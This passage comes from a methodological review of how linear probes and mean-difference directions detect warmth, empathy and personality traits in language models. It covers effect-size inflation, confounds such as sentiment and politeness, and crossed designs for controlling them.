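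Cadile tested whether the empathy probe relied on obvious vocabulary by deleting 41 words, such as "compassion" and "understanding", from the test texts, an average of 13.5 deletions per pair. The gap between the averages fell from 5.2 to 4.7, but the AUC was too close to its maximum to reflect the drop and stayed at 1. The probe therefore doesn't depend heavily on those 41 words, though it may still depend on other wording, such as the talk of objectives and strategy in the efficient responses.

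Cadile then compared Phi-3's scores with human ratings of 12 texts that Phi-3 had written, on a scale from 0 (not empathic) to 2 (empathic). The correlation was 0.71 for the direction at layer 8. This is a harder test than separating two extremes, because some of the texts were moderately empathic. But with only 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.91.

The other two models' directions hardly agreed with the human ratings of these texts, with correlations of −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin. Cadile suggests that each model represents empathy in its own coordinates, so a direction from one is meaningless in another. That can't explain the weak correlations, because the three models' activations have different numbers of coordinates (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096), so each direction could only score activations from its own model. The directions may respond to different properties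 of the texts, which would be a more serious problem for calling all three "empathy". Or 12 texts may be too few to tell, since the intervals reach 0.53 for Qwen and 0.68 for Dolphin.

The direction could also measure what Cadile calls "absence of task focus", since the prompt for the non-empathic responses described a "task-focused AI assistant". A direction for task focus would separate these texts just as well as a direction for empathy, and a *d* of 3.9 is compatible with both. (Cadile's attempts to change the models' behaviour with the directions had mixed success.)

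### Scoring the texts that defined the direction

Cadile calculated the gaps and spreads on held-out texts. Some researchers use the training texts instead, which can make *d* far too high. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* defines the same ratio, called the "discriminability index", on the activations that produced the direction.

Suppose that activations have *p* independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that there are *n* texts in each group. If the groups don't really differ, the accidental difference between their averages still has a length of about √(2*p*/*n*), as in the earlier noise example. The mean-difference direction points exactly along it, and the standard deviation within each group is about 1, so

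*d on the training texts ≈ √(2p/n)*

With 4,096 coordinates and 50 texts per group, this is 12.8. On new texts, the same direction would have a *d* of about zero.

Now suppose that the groups really do differ, by 3 standard deviations along one direction. A researcher who knew that direction would get a *d* of 3 and an accuracy of 93%. The estimated difference contains the real difference plus the accidental one, so its squared length is about 9 + 2*p*/*n*. Only the real part carries over to new texts. Its dot product with the estimated difference is about 9, and dividing by the length gives

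*d on new texts ≈ 9 / √(9 + 2p/n)*

With the same numbers, this is 0.68, an accuracy of 63%. On the training texts, *d* would be 13.1, barely higher than the 12.8 from pure noise. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) proves a general version of this result for large numbers of coordinates and texts. When the coordinates far outnumber the texts, the error rate approaches 50%, even if the difference is real.

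They also show that the result changes when coordinates vary together, as they do in language models. One measure of how many directions the activations really use is the *participation ratio*:

*PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²*

Here each *λᵢ* is the variance along one principal component. The ratio equals the number of coordinates if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variation lies along a single line. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models with 768 coordinates and found a ratio of about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that in six larger models, with about 5,000 dimensions, 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variation.

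When the noise is correlated, the participation ratio replaces *p* in the formula for the training texts. The next table shows how much this matters with 50 texts per group, assuming that all the variation is spread equally over the given number of directions and that the real difference lies within the space they span.

| Directions that vary | *d* on training texts, no real difference | *d* on new texts, true *d* of 3 | Accuracy on new texts |
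|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 0.68 | 63% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 92% |

The figures for 4,096 directions illustrate the danger but don't predict results in a real model. Cadile's held-out *d* of 3.9 from only 35 pairs would be very unlikely if Phi-3's 3,072 coordinates varied independently.

A *d* calculated on the training texts is hard to interpret. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed mean-difference directions from 200 social media posts about self-harm and 200 other posts, then calculated *d* on the same posts. They describe the results for all four models, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.26, as large effects. The lowest came from Gemma-3-4B, whose activations have 2,560 coordinates. Independent noise in that many coordinates would produce a *d* of 5.1, so Gemma's activations clearly vary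 along far fewer directions. But noise with a participation ratio of 50 would also produce a *d* of 0.71, so this result alone is not evidence of a self-harm direction.

Logistic regression probes provide better evidence. On Gemma, they had a cross-validated AUC of 0.817, the highest of the four models. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer from the high AUC and low *d* that Gemma spreads information about self-harm over many directions. Another possible explanation is the single dominant coordinate that Martorell and Bianchi found in Gemma 3 models. This coordinate can lower *d* by enlarging the spread along a plain mean difference, but a trained probe can learn to ignore it.

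### What else changes the effect size

The effect size *d* depends on the texts as well as the model. When Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros repeated their analysis on a second collection of posts, *d* rose in all four models, to between 1.18 and 2.08. They attribute the increase to more figurative language in the first collection and cleaner labels in the second.

The effect size also depends on the wording of the texts that define the direction. Noël wrote six ways to tell a model that it was facing a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations. The tasks and the texts used for scoring stayed the same. The score was the distance of the AUC from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Depending on the wording, the correlation between score and model size ranged from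 −0.99 to 0.94. A researcher who finds a higher score for warmth in a larger model should therefore check whether the result holds with other wordings.

More extreme texts also give a higher *d*. Suppose people rate a large collection of ordinary messages for warmth, and the projections on a warmth direction correlate with the ratings at 0.5. If both are normally distributed and a researcher splits the collection at the median rating, *d* is 0.87 and accuracy is about 67%. Keeping only the warmest 5% and the coldest 5% raises *d* to 2.3 and accuracy to 88%, with the same model and direction. Austin and Steyerberg make a similar point about medicine, where the same model distinguishes between patients better in a more varied population.

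Texts written on instruction are often more extreme than natural ones, because the writer is told to show either a high or a low level of the trait. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) used natural replies to people seeking emotional support. For each of two parts of empathy, understanding a person's experience and responding to their feelings, Jisun took 100 replies with the highest human rating and 100 with the lowest. On held-out replies, the mean-difference directions in three models had a *d* of 1.33 to 2.32, compared with up to 3.9 in Cadile's study.

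Jisun then used a separate, smaller language model to predict each label from the text, and removed the part of the projections that varied with this prediction. The remaining *d* was between 0.67 and 1.10. This correction may remove some real empathy along with superficial wording, since the smaller model's predictions also depend on meaning. The two studies also differ in their models, definitions of empathy and choice of tokens, so the extremeness of the texts may explain only part of the gap between their results.

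Uniform texts raise *d* by reducing the spread within each group. Cadile used five scenarios. If more varied situations had doubled the variance within each group without changing the gap between the group means, Phi-3's *d* at layer 12 would have been 2.7 instead of 3.9. Fifty pairs of sentences about Ruth and her neighbour would probably give a higher *d* than 50 pairs about neighbours, nurses and tax inspectors, even if the warmth direction and the average difference in warmth were the same.

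## Probe studies of warmth and personality

The most direct study of warmth so far, by Deas and McKeown, used texts that three models wrote in the voices of friendly and unfriendly users. These texts were far more varied than fifty pairs of sentences about one neighbour, which would make a narrow test of warmth. The study also applied its probes to messages from real users. It concerns the warmth that a model attributes to the user. Evidence about the personality of a character that a model is playing comes from other studies, most of which measure several traits at once.

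### Warm and cold users

The three models were Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote 274,830 messages. The published counts imply that, of the 131 trait words for warmth or coldness, 63 were warm and 68 cold. Deas and McKeown ran each message back through the model that had written it and recorded the activations at every layer. They trained logistic regression probes on these activations to predict whether the trait word in the instruction was warm or cold, using five-fold cross-validation. They trained separate probes for competence.

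The warmth probes were 80 to 90% accurate, and the competence probes were 75 to 85% accurate. In both the MLP and the residual stream, scores rose quickly through the early layers, peaked before or around the middle of each model, and then slowly declined. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 layers can't have inflated the scores much, because each fold contains about 55,000 messages.

As a baseline, Deas and McKeown trained bag-of-words classifiers on counts of up to 10,000 different words. The probes beat these classifiers at most layers in all three models, even with only part of the training data. The classifiers did better on warmth than on competence, with an F1 score nearly 20% higher. For warmth, the F1 score combines the share of "warm" labels that are correct with the share of warm messages that the classifier finds.

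Vocabulary partly explains this. "Hello", "could" and "wondering" were more common in Llama 3.1 8B's warm messages, and "why", "just" and "even" were more common in its cold ones. This looks like the difference between a polite request and an impatient demand. A probe could do well on these messages by detecting only politeness, which differs from warmth because a polite person can still mean harm.

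Annotators agreed with the labels more for warmth (a kappa of 0.75) than for competence (0.60). With balanced pairs, a kappa of 0.75 means they picked the intended message about 88% of the time. Comparing two messages is easier than labelling one by itself, so under the normal-distribution formulas in the previous section, a rater who gets 88% of pairs right would get only about 79% of single messages right. The probes may therefore be about as accurate as people at recovering these labels.

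### Why the models' own answers did worse

The models' answers about "me" were near chance because they labeled the user warm in 96 to 100% of cases, although only about 48% of the messages were warm.

The comparison with the probes is not quite fair to the models, because each probe learned its threshold between warm and cold from more than 200,000 labelled messages, while the models had no examples. A model that gives the answer "warm" a probability of 99% after a kind message and 90% after a rude one will call both users warm, even though its probabilities separate the messages perfectly. Comparing AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, would show how much of the gap comes from the models' bias towards answering "warm".

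Asking about the author of a text instead of "me" improved accuracy, but it also led Llama 3.2 1B to call only 21% of authors warm. A model's self-report can thus change from almost always favourable to mostly unfavourable without any change in the message.

### Familiar trait words in the test folds

According to the paper's appendix, the probes used the software's default settings. The appendix doesn't mention keeping all the messages from one trait word in the same fold. If the folds were random, nearly every trait word in a test fold also appeared in the training set. Each warmth word produced 2,090 messages, so about 1,670 would have been in the training set and about 420 in the test fold.

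In that case, the 80 to 90% accuracy measures how well a probe labels new messages from familiar trait words. Random folds would also make the result look more precise than it is. If the messages, about 274,000 in all, were independent, an accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. At the other extreme, if a probe got all of a word's messages right or all of them wrong, there would be only 131 independent results, and the 95% interval would run from 78 to 90%. Even 78% is far above guessing, so the uncertainty is about how well the result carries over to new words.

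Another limit, which grouped folds would not remove, is that each model wrote the messages it later read. The probes therefore recover the model's own associations with words like "friendly". Deas and McKeown intended this, because people also differ in the impressions they form. But real friendly users may not write the way a model expects.

### The same probes on real messages

To test the probes on natural text, Deas and McKeown took the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. They kept only English messages of 10 to 100 words without code or tables. The messages had no warmth labels, so they could not measure the probes' accuracy and instead examined whether the readings were related to other variables.

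A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rated each of the models' answers from 1 to 9. A higher warmth reading predicted a better rating in all three models, after controlling for the competence reading and the lengths of the message and the answer. As the probe's probability of "warm" goes from 0 to 1, the odds of a higher rating increase by a factor of 2.9 for Llama 3.2 1B, 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 for OLMo. Without these controls, answers to warm messages scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on average.

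This doesn't show that the models gave better answers because the user seemed warm. Cold-sounding messages may ask for harder things. In the real messages, words about work were somewhat more common in those the Llama 3.1 8B probe labelled cold. If the rating model saw the questions, it may also have rated answers to polite ones higher.

The results for hedging were less consistent. Deas and McKeown counted hedging terms and similar vague or inflated expressions in the answers. All three models used more of them with users the probes classified as incompetent. For users classified as warm, the regression predicted fewer from Llama 3.2 1B, more from OLMo, and no clear difference from Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo's simple averages showed the opposite of its regression result, at 0.78 terms per answer to a warm message and 1.18 per answer to a cold one. A relationship that changes sign depending on the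 control variables is poor evidence that the probe has found something the model uses.

The warmth and competence readings had a weak negative correlation (−0.15, −0.27 and −0.12 in the three models). If both probes were measuring how favourable a message sounds, the correlation should have been strongly positive, so this result is the study's best evidence that the warmth probe detects something more specific. The balanced training data encouraged the probes to separate the two traits, but did not guarantee that they would do so on real messages.

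However, the cues may differ between generated and real messages. Question words such as "what" and "how" were more common in the cold messages that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, but among real messages they were more common in those that its probe labelled warm. Either the probe was relying on other features all along, or the same words go with different features when real people use them. The probe's accuracy on generated messages may therefore not hold for real ones.

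### Lower scores for African American Language

Deas and McKeown also ran the probes on 400 tweets, half in African American Language (a variety of English that many African Americans speak) and half in what they call White Mainstream English. For Llama 3.1 8B, tweets whose wording was more strongly associated with African American Language had lower warmth readings (a correlation of −0.32) and lower competence readings (−0.52). The two groups of tweets may have differed in topic and mood, so the researchers repeated the test on matched pairs of texts, one in each variety. The versions in African American Language again scored lower on both traits. The difference, relative to how much it varied between pairs, was about six times as large for competence as for warmth.

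Deas and McKeown interpret these results as reflecting a stereotype that the model learned from its training data. The probe may instead have learned to associate warmth with phrases like "I was wondering if you could", and so give a lower score to anyone who writes differently. In either case, a developer who used this probe to find hostile users would wrongly flag speakers of African American Language more often.

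In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used a more controlled test to study the other dimension, competence. They calculated a mean-difference direction from short statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and novices, then added a line giving the user's job to questions about 20 professions. In nearly every profession, the expertise reading was higher when the job matched the question. But it also changed with details that should not matter. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it was high for users who described themselves as low-income. A similar test for warmth would keep the user's request the same and add a line that shows goodwill or hostility, so the researcher knows which way the reading should move.

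### Agreeableness in fictional characters

Frising and Balcells studied personas instead of users. They used the Big Five, a standard model of personality whose traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Agreeableness is the closest to warmth. Its ten questionnaire items include "I have a soft heart", "I make people feel at ease" and, scored in reverse, "I insult people". None of the ten is about honesty or fairness, so the trait covers the friendly and empathetic side of warmth better than the moral side.

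Llama 3.3 70B scored the 406 characters itself, answering the 50-item questionnaire as each one and briefly explaining every answer. It disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as Tony Soprano, citing loyalty to family and friends, but strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. Frising and Balcells used the explanations as the character descriptions in their prompts, then fitted a direction for each trait to the resulting activations. Because the scores and descriptions both come from the model, an error in how it portrays a character will affect both in the same way, and the probe will not reveal it.

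How well the directions fit the scores is not very informative, because averaging by score left at most 41 points per trait, and a regression could fit those perfectly even if the scores were shuffled. The directions for different traits were nearly at right angles, as are most pairs of random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so the angles are not very informative either. The similarity between a trait's directions from the three reading positions is more informative, though all three came from the same characters.

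The main evidence is therefore a test on new material. Frising and Balcells took adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, and asked the model to respond in keeping with each adjective. They projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto the trait's direction. The two groups of adjectives separated cleanly for every trait, most clearly in the middle to late layers. A direction that had merely fitted 41 points by chance would not do this, so the directions do contain information about personality. (Using them to change the model's behaviour worked much less reliably.)

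However, the agreeableness direction might instead track general approval, because adjectives for agreeable people, such as "kind", are mostly flattering, and those for disagreeable people, such as "rude", are mostly unflattering. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether the direction also separates "organised" from "careless", which it shouldn't if it tracks agreeableness specifically.

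### Agreeable or just favourable

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, used first-person statements that a language model had written for each Big Five trait, 300 that fit the trait and 300 that didn't. They searched Llama 3 8B's last layer for a subset of coordinates with unusual values on the statements that fit, instead of training a linear probe. They then measured *precision*, the share of flagged statements that fit the trait, and *recall*, the share of fitting statements that the method flagged.

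The method distinguished agreeable from disagreeable statements with precision and recall above 0.99. When the alternatives were statements that fit the other personality traits, precision fell to 0.42 and recall to 0.71, so more than half of the statements flagged as agreeable actually fit another trait.

The results for the other traits suggest that precision was low because the method relied largely on how favourable a statement sounds. Precision was between 0.47 and 0.57 for conscientiousness, openness and extraversion, but 0.90 for neuroticism, the only one of the five traits that most people would not want. The method could pick out the unflattering trait but had trouble telling the flattering ones apart. The model may still have the information needed to do so, since a probe trained specifically to separate agreeable statements from conscientious ones might do better. But the results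 show that a method can distinguish a trait from its opposite almost perfectly and still do poorly at distinguishing it from similar traits.

### A comparison with human ratings

Frising and Balcells chose their characters from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used the ratings themselves, about 77 million of them. Each rating places a character between two opposites, such as warm and cold or brave and cowardly. For each of 385 such scales, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday scenarios as characters from either end, averaged the activations over its responses, and calculated a mean-difference direction from these averages.

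They first tested whether traits are related in the model as they are in people's ratings. If people tend to rate the same characters as both warm and forgiving, the model's directions for those traits should be similar. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the correlations between ratings and the correlations between directions agreed closely (*r* = 0.77). Removing near-synonyms lowered this to 0.71, so they account for only part of the agreement. On a smaller set of 220 scales, the agreement was 0.78 with characters' names in the prompts and 0.64 with trait words alone.

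Two principal components accounted for 59% of the variation among the directions. One ran from ignorant to knowledgeable, and the other from cold to warm. These match the two dimensions that psychologists find in people's impressions of others. The scales that counted most towards the warm component included joyful–miserable and sunny–gloomy as well as friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind, so a direction along this component would respond to both cheerfulness and good intentions. This may accurately reflect how people judge others, but it is a drawback for measuring good intentions alone.

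Geng and colleagues then tested these directions on quoted lines from 256 characters they had not used to build the directions. For each character, they compared the model's readings on all 385 scales with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and it rose to 0.40 when they used only the 195 scales where the model's structure best matched people's. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the directions were not just detecting words like "friendly".

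Each correlation is calculated across the traits of one character, so it does not show how well the warm–cold direction ranks different characters by warmth. Some of the agreement could also come from what fictional characters have in common. If most characters are more interesting than boring, for example, a model that gave everyone the same typical profile would still score above zero. Shuffling the characters would rule this out, but the significance test shuffled the traits instead.

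About 5 to 7% of the characters had negative correlations, depending on the set of scales, because the model's readings reflect how a character talks, while people also consider what the character does. For example, Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and the model's readings of his lines were cold and self-interested, but people who know the story rate him as warm.

### Personas that cosine similarity misses

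Researchers sometimes compare activations by calculating the cosine between them, without a probe or labelled direction. Two replies by the same persona can have a low cosine if their topics differ. For example, suppose the first coordinate represents topic and the second represents warmth. A warm text about taxes is at (10, 1), a cold text about taxes is at (10, −1), and a warm text about gardening is at (−10, 1). The cosine between the two texts about taxes is 0.98, and the cosine between the two warm texts is −0.98. The cosine mostly reflects topic, even though the second coordinate separates warm from cold perfectly.

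Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, found a similar problem in real models. They wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Three models played each persona in 20 conversations of 15 turns. The task was to identify the persona from the residual stream at the last token before each reply. One method was a linear probe. The other looked for the ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity and used their personas as the prediction. These are the AUCs, averaged over personas:

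| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, within ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, all coordinates | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, within the first ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Cosine similarity missed much of what the probe detected. When Sun and colleagues first projected the activations onto ten directions from the probe's weights, cosine similarity recovered more than half of the difference. Projecting onto the ten directions of greatest variation instead made the results slightly worse, so reducing the number of dimensions alone was not enough. Similarly, in the example above, keeping only the direction of greatest variation would keep the topic and discard warmth.

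The problem did not appear on single sentences labelled for sentiment, where projecting onto the probe's directions made little difference or lowered the score. Projecting also made almost no difference in Qwen and Mistral when the researchers used only the first turn or only the fifteenth. Using a single turn left about ten training examples per persona, which may be too few to find good directions. In Llama and Mistral, personas became harder to tell apart as the conversation went on, even within directions fitted to all the turns. Llama's AUC fell from 0.942 at the first turn to 0.871 at the fifteenth, a larger change than the limit Sun and colleagues had set in advance.

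The probe's high scores don't show that it measures personality traits. Each conversation was kept within a single fold, but the same 30 personas and five topics appeared in both training and testing. Each persona also had its own fixed system prompt in the model's input, so the probe could score well by detecting the prompt. The comparison between the methods still holds, because the prompt was available to both. A researcher therefore can't conclude that a model doesn't distinguish warm replies from cold ones just because their activations are similar overall. This is not a reason to avoid taking the cosine between an activation and a warmth direction, since the direction already comes from labelled texts.

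### Labels, texts and targets

The studies differ in where the labels come from, what the model reads and whose trait the label describes:

| Study | Source of the labels | Texts used to find the direction | Whose trait | Test on other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deas and McKeown | Trait word in the instruction | The model's own messages | An imagined user | Real messages without warmth labels |
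| Fuentes and Mueller | The researchers | Short statements about expertise | The user | Questions with the user's job added |
| Frising and Balcells | The model's questionnaire answers | Character descriptions and answers in character | The assigned persona | New adjectives |
| Cintas and colleagues | A language model | First-person statements | The speaker of the statement | Statements about other traits |
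| Geng and colleagues | Instruction, checked by another model | Responses in character | The assigned persona | Quoted lines, with human ratings |
| Sun and colleagues | The persona's prompt | Conversations in character | The assigned persona | New conversations with the same personas |

In most of these studies, the label records what a model was told to write or how a model rated the text, as in Cadile's study of empathy. The probe's accuracy then depends partly on how faithfully and stereotypically the model followed its instructions. Human ratings are a better standard, and Geng and colleagues have by far the most of them, but agreement was much weaker in their study, with a typical correlation of 0.33. Some of the drop comes from using lines written to tell a story instead of responses written to display a trait, and the lower figure is a better guide to what to expect from ordinary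 text.

The choice of texts and measures may also explain why the studies disagree about the best layer. Deas and McKeown found warmth easiest to read near the middle of their models, while Cintas and colleagues found the clearest separation in the last third of the layers, measured along the leading principal components. A probe can find a trait in a middle layer even if it accounts for little of the variation there, but the leading components show a trait only if it is one of the main differences between the texts. Neither result identifies a layer where warmth is stored.

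The targets are the hardest to compare, because a direction that works for one may fail for another. Deas and McKeown trained their probes on users' messages, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether they could measure the warmth of a chatbot's replies. Geng and colleagues did switch targets, building their directions while the model was playing a character and applying them while it was reading someone else's lines. The positive correlations suggest that the two share some structure. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that one direction tracks the emotion of whoever is speaking, but nobody has yet shown the same for warmth in a conversation between a user and a chatbot.

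## Tests of whether the direction tracks warmth or something that goes with it

A direction can score well on new texts, about the right person, and still track a *nuisance feature*: a property other than warmth that differs between the warm and cold groups. Seven such features are especially likely. A careless researcher, or a language model writing to order, might put any of these pairs in a contrastive set:

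| Nuisance feature | Sentence in the warm group | Sentence in the cold group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | "The cake Omar baked for us was superb." | "The cake Omar baked for us was burnt." |
| Politeness | "Could you possibly close the door, please?" | "Close the door." |
| Agreement | "Yes, you should lend him the money." | "No, you shouldn't lend him the money." |
| Emotional vocabulary | "My heart aches for you." | "I'll drive over and fix your boiler tonight." |
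| Length | "Come in, sit down, and tell me all about your week." | "Come in." |
| Topic | "Let's plan your sister's wedding." | "Let's check your tax return." |
| Second-person address | "I kept a seat for you." | "I kept a seat for Leila." |

A close friend could say any of the sentences labeled cold, so none of them is really cold. A direction built from hundreds of these warm and cold pairs could separate new pairs of the same kind perfectly without measuring warmth.

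Several of these features often occur together. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied habits that earlier research had found more common in women's English, including hedges ("I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". They had GPT-4 write two versions of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, one with more of these habits and one with fewer. A probe that learned warmth from such cues would probably score women's messages higher than men's, whatever the writers intended. The versions with more of these habits also had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the others, yet the models' replies to them were no more polite. A probe that detects polite requests may therefore be a poor guide to how polite the replies are.

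### Why sentiment is the hardest to exclude

In ordinary writing, sentiment and warmth go together. About nine in ten of the posts that Ayesh and colleagues used came from an earlier dataset that also labelled each post's overall sentiment. These labels correlated at 0.73 with ratings of the target's sociability and at 0.72 with ratings of trust. Trust and sociability correlated with each other at 0.79, and competence, which isn't part of warmth, correlated with them at 0.67 and 0.68. The ratings are noisy enough that even two identical qualities would correlate at only about 0.84. People who post about politicians seem mostly to like or dislike the whole person.

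The exceptions are the most useful posts for testing a probe, because a direction for general approval should do badly on them. In 159 of the 1,633 pairs of post and target, the ratings had different signs. For example, a post that compared Donald Trump to Hitler got −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +2 for competence.

A researcher can also correct for sentiment statistically. Suppose a direction's projections correlate at 0.5 with sociability and at 0.6 with sentiment. The *partial correlation*, which estimates the relationship with sociability among posts of equal sentiment, is

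*(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.73) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.73²)) = 0.11*

Correcting for sentiment removes almost all of the apparent evidence that the direction tracks warmth. Errors in the sentiment labels would make the correction incomplete, so even 0.11 would tend to be too high.

Sentiment is also very easy to find inside a model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a sentence about a film and recorded the activations at the adjective. They calculated a direction in five ways, including the mean difference, logistic regression and a clustering method that uses no labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the cosine between any two of the five directions was at least 0.73, and between the mean difference and logistic regression it was 0.99. The mean-difference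 direction also reflected context. In 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", its reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers 89% of the time.

More recent methods need even less labelling. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes a way to find a direction for *valence*, or how positive or negative a text is, using only the names of nine emotions and about 450 unlabelled sentences. The same method works in models of images, sound and brain recordings. Because valence is so easy to find, it is safest to assume that a new warmth direction partly tracks it until a test shows otherwise.

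### Matching the texts and deleting telltale words

Researchers can control for a feature that goes with warmth, such as agreement with the user, by matching the warm and cold texts on it before the model reads them. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had language models write five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the facts, the advice and the degree of agreement the same. For 503 of the prompts, the answer had to contradict something the user believed. Another model checked these answers and found that none endorsed the belief, even when they were very warm. Agreement therefore can't explain the difference between the warm and cold answers in this set.

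Length was harder to control. The very warm answer was longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of prompts, by an average of 7.7 words over all prompts. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how well simple classifiers could sort the answers into cold, neutral and warm:

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always choosing the same category) | 40% |
| Number of words | 48% |
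| Length, punctuation and counts of "we" and "you" words | 66% |
| Weighted frequencies of words | 74% |

A probe on these answers would have to score above 74%, not 40%, to show that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. Ogasawara and colleagues also describe a way to prune a dataset by dropping the pairs that surface features separate most easily. On a benchmark of true and false answers, this lowered the AUC of a surface-only classifier from 0.715 to 0.528. But pruning is a problem for warmth, because some surface features are ways of being warm. People who care about a listener tend to say "you" and to take their time, so a dataset without these habits would contain only unusual kinds of warmth.

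Another approach is to delete telltale words from the test texts, as Cadile did with 41 empathy words. The words need to be deleted before the model reads the text. Ignoring the activations at those words is not enough, because Tigges and colleagues found that models also collect sentiment at later, neutral tokens such as commas. Even then, deletion only rules out the words on the list. Almost any list would leave in many phrases that merely sound nice, as well as warm sentences with no warm words, such as "I drove all night to sit with her."

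Reading a later layer, where the model has processed the meaning further, can reduce the problem without removing it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For example, a model's representation of "Ruth asked the man next door to come in" should be closer to that of "Ruth invited her neighbour inside" than to that of "Ruth asked the man next door to clear off". Shared words caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the late layers. Averaging over all the tokens generally gave better results than using the last one.

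Errors due to shared words were most common in the middle layers, even though a classifier was least accurate there at identifying the word from the activations. Deas and McKeown's warmth probes worked best near the middle, so they may still have relied on wording. Rizwan and colleagues found that wording affects the activations at every layer, but they measured distances over all the coordinates. A probe can give most coordinates no weight, so a particular probe may not rely on wording.

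The October 2026 study *Structured but Silent* directly tests probes on misleading wording. The probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it would change something in the world. In one misleading request, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

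The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 94% of ordinary requests right but only 60% of misleading ones, counting a request as right only if all three predictions were correct. The best text-only classifier got 86% and 39% right, respectively. The probes' lead was larger on the misleading requests, so they do detect something beyond obvious wording. The results for three other models were similar. The drop varied by question. The probe for changes to the world was still 97% accurate on requests designed to mislead about that question, while the probe for processing was only 67% accurate on the requests aimed at it.

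Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and the researchers kept only those with an identifiable false cue. The drop therefore shows how performance changes in difficult cases, not how often such cases occur. A similar set for warmth would contain harsh messages in sweet language and kind messages in blunt language. A probe with 94% accuracy on ordinary texts could do much worse on that set.

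### Testing on another kind of text

Training a probe on some topics and testing it on others can rule out topic as the explanation for its success. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a probe that used Llama 3 8B's activations just before its reply to predict whether the model would agree with a user. The probe had an AUC of 0.81 on topics not used in training, a result that vocabulary specific to the training topics could not have produced. A researcher who built a warmth direction from short stories could test it on emails, which differ in length, format and typical phrases.

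A direction that tracks a nuisance feature can still appear to detect warmth in new texts if the feature accompanies warmth there too. General approval may have carried over in this way when Frising and Balcells tested their agreeableness direction on new adjectives. Testing on new texts gives evidence that the direction isn't tracking sentiment only if some of those texts are warm but negative, or cold but positive.

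### A two-by-two design

A *crossed* set contains every combination of warmth and sentiment equally often. Here is one with a manager speaking to a temporary worker who has applied for a permanent job:

| | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Great news, you got the job, and I'm delighted to be working with you." | "Awful news, you didn't get the job, and I'm upset to be losing you." |
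| Cold | "Great news, you didn't get the job, and I'm delighted to be losing you." | "Awful news, you got the job, and I'm upset to be working with you." |

The warm negative sentence is a kind refusal, and the cold positive one is a cheerful insult. All four sentences have 14 words, share a topic, contain "you" twice and end on the same word. Every word appears equally often in the warm and cold sentences, so a classifier that only adds up a weight for each word must have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

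The test needs more than one such group of four. Both cold sentences here describe the news in a way that would surprise the listener, so a direction for incongruity would also separate the warm sentences from the cold ones. Other groups should include cold sentences that aren't surprising, such as "The soup is delicious, but I made it for people I like". People should rate all the sentences for both warmth and sentiment, to check that the two are crossed. In cross-validation, the four sentences in a group should be in the same fold.

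The researcher then calculates four average activations: *w₊* and *w₋* for the warm sentences with positive and negative sentiment, and *c₊* and *c₋* for the cold ones. The warmth contrast *W* compares warm with cold at each level of sentiment, and the sentiment contrast *S* compares positive with negative at each level of warmth:

*W = [(w₊ − c₊) + (w₋ − c₋)] / 2*

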